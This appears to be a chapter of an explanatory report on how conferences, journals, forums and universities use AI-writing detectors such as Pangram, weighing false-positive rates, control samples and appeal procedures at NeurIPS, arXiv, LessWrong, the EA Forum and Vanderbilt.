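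A flag from a well-tested detector is a better reason to start asking questions than a teacher's hunch, but it is a poor basis for deciding the case by itself. How much evidence the university needs depends on what it does next. Asking to see drafts takes an honest student perhaps half an hour, so odds only slightly better than even that the essay is AI-written could justify it. A penalty needs odds of 20 to 1. With a 1% false-positive rate and a prevalence of 10%, a flag gives odds of 10 to 1, and failing to produce drafts, on the invented figures above, multiplies them by four, to 40 to 1. Where only 2% of essays are AI-written, a flag and missing drafts together give about 7 to 1, and the university would need more evidence, such as a supervised piece of writing, before it punished anyone.

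## How conferences, forums and universities act on flags

In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran a detector on every submission to its position paper track. It rejected 178 papers without review. For another 123, it told authors to show that they had followed the track's AI rule or face rejection. The two groups made up 31% of the 969 submissions. The track's chairs published their tests, thresholds and reasons, so outsiders can check most of what they did.

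### The rule at NeurIPS

Position papers argue for a point of view instead of reporting new results. The track allowed authors to use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper itself, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Breaking it could lead to rejection.

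NeurIPS (2026) gives the chairs' reasons. Chatbot prose can read smoothly and still depart from what the authors meant, and reviewers have to find out whether it does. If the text is sound, it is unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accept that a careful author could check every line and use AI only to rephrase, but a reader cannot tell whether the author did so. The chairs would have had to take authors at their word, and they decided that too many papers looked suspect to do that.

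These reasons would hold even if no detector existed. But a conference with hundreds of submissions needs a way to enforce the rule, and the chairs chose Pangram 3.3.2.

### The scores and the control

Pangram split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flagged each window it gave a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flagged. A score of 100% means that every window had enough AI-like text to be flagged, but humans may still have written some of the sentences.

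The chairs compared the submissions with papers from other years and venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers in style and content. The chairs used FAccT's 2022 papers as the negative control because they predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Number | Score 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
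| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 159 control papers was flagged, so by the rule of three the false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.9%. At that rate, about 18 of the 2026 position papers would have scored 50% or more if humans had written them all. About 680 did, so the control is easily large enough to show that AI text was common in the track.

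The 2025 FAccT papers were all written by people with access to chatbots, yet only two of the 204 reached 50% on Pangram. If both were human work, the false-positive rate would be about 1%, with an upper bound of 3.5%. At least for this kind of writing, Pangram's error rate doesn't seem to have risen much as people got used to reading chatbot prose.

FAccT papers are an imperfect substitute for NeurIPS submissions because they had all been accepted. Weaker writers and people with less English probably make up a larger share of submissions than of published papers. The NeurIPS position paper track began only in 2025, so it has no submissions from before ChatGPT, but NeurIPS holds thousands from its other tracks, including papers it rejected. The FAccT papers are also public, so Pangram may have trained on some of them. This is less likely for papers published in 2022 than for older ones, because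 Pangram says it takes its human text from 2021 and earlier.

### Shorter windows

The chairs worried that a 300-word window might be flagged because of a few AI sentences that the rule allowed, so they ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words. They also tried 50-word windows on ten position papers they had generated with ChatGPT, to see how much AI text the shorter windows would miss.

| | Default windows | About 100 words | About 50 words |
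|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 submissions scoring 50% or more | 70.5% | 62.3% | |
| 2026 submissions scoring 90% or more | 42.7% | 12.7% | |
| 2026 submissions scoring 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% | |
| ChatGPT papers scoring 50% or more | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ChatGPT papers scoring 90% or more | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

They chose 100 words, which cut the number of papers scoring 90% or more from about 414 to about 123. But the change also let through three of the ten ChatGPT papers, which scored below 90%. With so small a sample, the true share missed could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

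The published control used the detector's default windows on 159 old papers, but the chairs based their decisions on 100-word windows. They do not report the old papers' scores on 100-word windows, so outsiders cannot tell how often the rule they applied flags human work, although repeating the scan would have taken little effort.

The rate is probably still low. A detector has less text to judge in a 100-word window and may wrongly flag more windows, but a paper with 60 windows needs 48 flags to reach 80%. If Pangram wrongly flagged 10% of human windows (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, such a paper would get about six flags. A human-written paper could reach 80% only if something throughout the text, such as the author's style or a translation program's wording, triggered the detector. The new windows therefore probably made the rule safer for most authors but left a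 few at high risk.

Another test of Pangram also points to a low false-positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which discusses the NeurIPS decision, reports that Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%, with an interval of 0.0005% to 0.11%). At the upper end of that interval, Pangram would flag about one of 969 human papers. Because abstracts are short, this test is closer than the FAccT control to what the chairs did, but it used Pangram's labels rather than the chairs' cut-offs.

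The same study found that Pangram called between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts fully human, depending on the field, and that the rate varied greatly with the version of the language model. An author who had a chatbot rewrite a whole position paper could therefore avoid a flag if they used a model whose text Pangram often misses.

Pangram released version 3.3.2 on 18 May 2026, four weeks before the authors' evidence was due. The chairs cite audits that found false-positive rates below 0.1%, but most of those audits must have tested earlier versions. Epoch AI's test did use 3.3.2 and found no errors in 495 passages.

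### The test of permitted uses

A low error rate on untouched old papers does not protect an author who used AI in a way that the rule allowed. To check this, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rework it in a dozen ways. They sorted the uses into three groups:

- Clearly allowed: proofreading and light copyediting.
- Borderline: heavy copyediting, reorganising the argument, several rounds of human and AI editing, and translation.
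- Clearly forbidden: writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing the claims or reasoning, writing from scratch, and writing from scratch with small human edits afterwards.

Pangram flagged the forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones. When a person began a passage and GPT-5.5 finished it, Pangram never flagged the passage if the model had written 20% or less of it.

The chairs describe this as a small test. If none of ten passages is flagged, the true rate for that use could still be as high as 26%. The chairs' summary doesn't make clear whether "permissible" covers the four borderline uses, which include translation. The original passages were in English, so they were presumably translated into another language and back. That only approximates the case of a researcher who drafts in Chinese, and the chairs don't report results for second-language writers.

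One real article did much worse than the ten passages. *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a test by the journal *Nature* on an article by Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario wrote the draft alone, used AI only to polish it, and edited the result by hand. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%. The AI polish may have been heavier than the chairs' light copyediting, but Vicario would call all the ideas and the whole first draft human. *Nature* also found that the same passage could score differently alone and inside the full article, which is a reason for caution about tests on isolated passages.

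### Who was rejected, and who could appeal

The chairs combined the scores with other information:

| Score | Other condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had sent in several single-author papers, at least one of them above 80%, or had another paper rejected under the rule | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
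| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Evidence due by 15 June 2026 |

About 123 papers scored 90% or more on the shorter windows, so roughly 46 of them must be among the 79 and the 22.

For the first 77 papers, the score was the only evidence, contrary to the advice of the detector's maker, Pangram. 张 reports that Pangram recommends institutions also look at drafts, notes, revision records and the writing process.

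The condition for the next 79 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an author whose ordinary prose triggers the detector would probably have two papers flagged, and the second flag would take away the right to appeal the first. Co-authors can also lose their paper because of something one of them submitted elsewhere.

The condition for the 22 does the most harm to authors who truthfully say they used no AI. Suppose two authors' papers each score 60%. One author used AI and says so, and the chairs take no action. The other used none, truthfully says so, and is rejected without appeal. The chairs had a good reason for the condition, since a false declaration is itself a breach. But they relied on the score to judge whether a declaration was false, so the rejection still depends entirely on the score being right.

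For each of the 123 papers, the authors could send a link to an online copy with its version history. They had to mark a version from before they used AI, the version just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no substance and that people had checked its work. This history is much better evidence than a detector score because it records how the text was written. The process suits authors who used AI responsibly, but those who used none have no "after AI" version to mark and would have to hope that the chairs accepted other evidence, which the chairs said they might.

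The rule published at submission asked authors for a declaration but did not tell them to keep a version history, so those who wrote offline may have had nothing to send. The chairs say that authors who use AI heavily should document it, and they expect such records to become normal in later years.

NeurIPS does not seem to have published the outcome of the appeals. Neither its August 2026 newsletter nor its October 2026 newsletter lists them as a topic. The number of successful appeals would help in judging the 80% threshold. If 60 of the 123 authors had produced convincing histories, for example, the threshold would look much too low for this purpose, and the 79 papers rejected in the same band without appeal would deserve review.

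### The objection from a rejected author

One researcher whose paper the NeurIPS track chairs rejected argued that they shouldn't base such a decision on an uncalibrated commercial detector. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran Pangram on the chairs' own papers and got scores between 24% and 69%, but said these scores don't necessarily mean that AI wrote the papers.

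How to interpret those scores depends on when the chairs wrote the papers. A score of 69% on a paper from 2019 would clearly be a false positive, far worse than any in the FAccT control. On a paper from 2025, it could reflect real AI help. PulseAugur doesn't report the papers' dates or the window sizes, and default windows tend to produce higher scores than the 100-word windows the chairs used. Under those rules, a score of 69% would have led to rejection only if the authors had declared no AI use.

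The complaint about calibration is partly right. The chairs tested the detector on old papers, which is more than many institutions do, but they never showed how often the final thresholds flag human writing. That rate is what matters for the people they rejected. The chairs could still publish it, since the 159 papers remain available.

The chairs put the burden of proof on authors, on the ground that the research community should not have to do the work of making finer distinctions among borderline cases. That reasoning is defensible for a conference, where a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, but it would be hard to accept at a university that was about to expel a student.

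### Decisions that rest on other evidence

arXiv took a different route in May 2026. It bans authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Examples are references to papers that do not exist and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. After the year is up, the author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Authors can appeal.

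This rule is unlikely to penalize innocent authors, because hardly anyone types a chatbot's offer of help into a paper by hand. Invented references are weaker evidence, since people also garble citations. As with detectors, arXiv could measure how often its reference checks wrongly flag human mistakes by running them on papers from before 2020, which predate chatbots. Because the standard is so strict, the rule will miss anyone who reads through the chatbot's output before posting.

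Enforcement also takes work. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that someone at arXiv would have to judge each case and answer each appeal. A study Richardson cites found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers on four preprint servers in 2025. If arXiv pursues only a few cases, Richardson said, authors will have little reason to change.

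Editors can also talk to authors to find out whether they know their own work. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited the authors to a conversation first. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, says that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment and didn't appear. Shah spoke to the other seven, and three of them could not answer basic questions about the problem they were studying, their notation or their results. All ten papers were eventually rejected.

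Authors who can't explain their own notation are a bad sign, whatever software they used, and a detector can't pick this up. But Shah chose papers that editors already thought were poor, and had no comparison group. Nobody knows how many authors of good papers would struggle with the same questions, especially when answering in a second language or about a part that a co-author wrote. The journal could find out by putting the questions to a few authors whose papers it was happy to send for review.

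Fiction publishers have less evidence to work with. 张 also recounts the case of *Shy Girl*, a novel by Mia Ballard that Pangram rated 78% AI-generated. Ballard denied using AI to write it, and the publisher Hachette then cancelled the American edition. Drafts could help in such a dispute, but a novelist can lose a contract even if no one ever establishes who wrote the book.

### Two forums

LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, tightened its rule on AI-assisted writing in March 2026. Its earlier guideline told authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to avoid typical chatbot style. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admit that this amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

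Under the new rule, text that a language model wrote or substantially edited must go into a marked block that names the model. Lightly edited text counts as human, and so does text that a person wrote after using AI for research. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, and now does so for established users as well as new ones. The moderators also lowered the threshold, but did not publish its value, a false-positive rate or any test on older posts. The post does not mention second-language writers.

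The comments under the post show that a detector's score can differ greatly from what the written rule implies. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, described dictating a rough draft, having Google's Gemini turn it into prose in a similar voice, and editing the result. Nanda thought that several popular posts made with heavy AI help would have needed the block. One moderator replied that all four posts Nanda had linked scored 0.0 on the site's detector and were fine. Another said the rule was not aimed at tidying up dictation. The moderators offered to review doubtful cases before publication if authors wrote to them.

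That flexibility helps authors who know about it. A new user whose post disappears automatically is less likely to know whom to ask, and may be writing in a second language. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a user with a TOEFL score above 90 describes having a comment removed under an earlier version of the rules. The user had written the comment without help, then asked a language model to check the grammar and phrasing, and usually accepted its changes, assuming the software knew English better. After the removal, the user began deleting anything that sounded too smooth and even putting mistakes back in.

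Whether that removal was a mistake depends on how much the model changed the text. Today's rule would allow a light edit but not a heavy one, and an English learner would have trouble telling the two apart. One reader, a professional editor, replied that slightly broken English was less off-putting than a chatbot's polish, and suggested asking the model only to fix typos. Another reader doubted that people can ignore broken English when they judge an argument.

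The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss charity and policy, chose a milder penalty. It has run Pangram on new posts since July 2026, and it labels flagged posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It had first asked authors to disclose AI use themselves, but some disclosed trivial help while others put a reassuring note above posts that a chatbot had mostly written.

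The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while the post is still a draft, and can dispute it by email or by reporting their own post. This is a good design for a fallible detector, because a wrong label does far less harm than a rejection and the author sees it before anyone else does. But the moderators trust Pangram because they have used it privately to decide whether posts needed disclosure, and they have not published a test on old posts.

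The forum's advice allows non-native English speakers to have a language model redraft a post, with a note saying so. Such a post would probably now get a label as well. The label would be right about the wording but could mislead readers about whose ideas the post contains, so the note is still worth writing.

Both forums have years of posts from before ChatGPT, many by people whose later posts they now check with the detector. They could run the detector on one old post per author at the current threshold and publish the number flagged. Pangram may have trained on some of these public posts, which could lower that number, but a high number would still be an immediate reason to raise the threshold.

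### Universities

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, the year Turnitin introduced it. Vanderbilt had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of up to 1%. At 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged around 750 of those papers. Bloomberg lists Vanderbilt among several major universities that dropped the tool over its accuracy.

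Vanderbilt's estimate of 750 wrongly flagged papers treated the maker's upper limit as a measured rate and assumed that people had written all 75,000 papers. That assumption was nearly true for 2022, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. Vanderbilt therefore already had an excellent pre-chatbot archive, written by its own students for its own courses. Running the detector on those papers would have replaced the estimate with a count. A hypothetical count of 40 would have meant a rate of about 0.05%, and the university might have decided differently. If the count had been 2,000, the case for switching the detector off would have been much stronger than the one Vanderbilt made.

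Vanderbilt's decision was sensible for a detector that had just appeared and that outsiders could not test, but it is weak evidence about the products of 2026. Some current guidance is still cautious for a different reason: the University of Kentucky tells its teachers that detectors vary widely in accuracy and that their accuracy changes as AI tools change, often within a single semester. If so, a university that tests its detector only when it buys the licence will soon be relying on an outdated result. It could rescan a fixed set of pre-chatbot essays before each marking period, along with some new AI-written ones.

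Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) went further in a paper for a leading security conference, concluding that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Their objection is partly about robustness, which is separate from false positives. A detector that almost never flags human writing can still be easy to fool, in which case it mainly catches careless students.

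A university that gives up detectors cannot count on its staff to notice AI-written work, or on more realistic assignments to prevent chatbot use. Jisc (2025), which advises British universities on technology, reports that Alexander Kofinas and colleagues studied "authentic" assessments, which imitate tasks from working life, and found that AI-written answers could pass the scrutiny of experienced academics.

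Pangram advises teachers who use a detector to first ask the student about AI use, with humility, and to look at evidence such as a Google document's revision history. The advice is sound, and it also lets the company blame any injustice on a teacher who did not follow it. A university that wants its staff to do this should put it in the misconduct rules, so that students can cite it.

### The rules side by side

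The table compares what a flagged person stands to lose with what that person can do about it. Vanderbilt is there for contrast.

| Institution | Penalty | Evidence besides the score | Appeal | Test on old human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 178 papers | Rejection without review | None for 77 papers, other submissions or the AI declaration for 101 | Not normally | 159 papers from another conference, with longer windows |
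| NeurIPS, 123 papers | Rejection unless the evidence convinces the chairs | Version history | Yes, by 15 June 2026 | The same |
| arXiv | One-year ban, then only peer-reviewed papers | Invented references or leftover chatbot text, with no score needed | Yes | None published |
| LessWrong | Automatic rejection of the post | Moderators' judgment in doubtful cases | Authors can write to the moderators | None published |
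| EA Forum | Public label | None for the automatic label | Yes, by email or a report | None published |
| Vanderbilt, from 2023 | None, as the detector is off | Not applicable | Not applicable | None, only an estimate from Turnitin's claimed rate |

None of these institutions has published a test on its own archive, but the American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes journals, has analysed its own. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale looked for AI text in manuscripts and reviewers' comments submitted to ten of the association's journals from 2021 to 2024. Nearly two years of that material predates ChatGPT, and because it consists of submissions, it includes papers that the journals rejected. The association now scans peer reviews with Pangram. 张 reports that when the association's staff asked one reviewer about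 a suspicious result, the reviewer admitted using AI.
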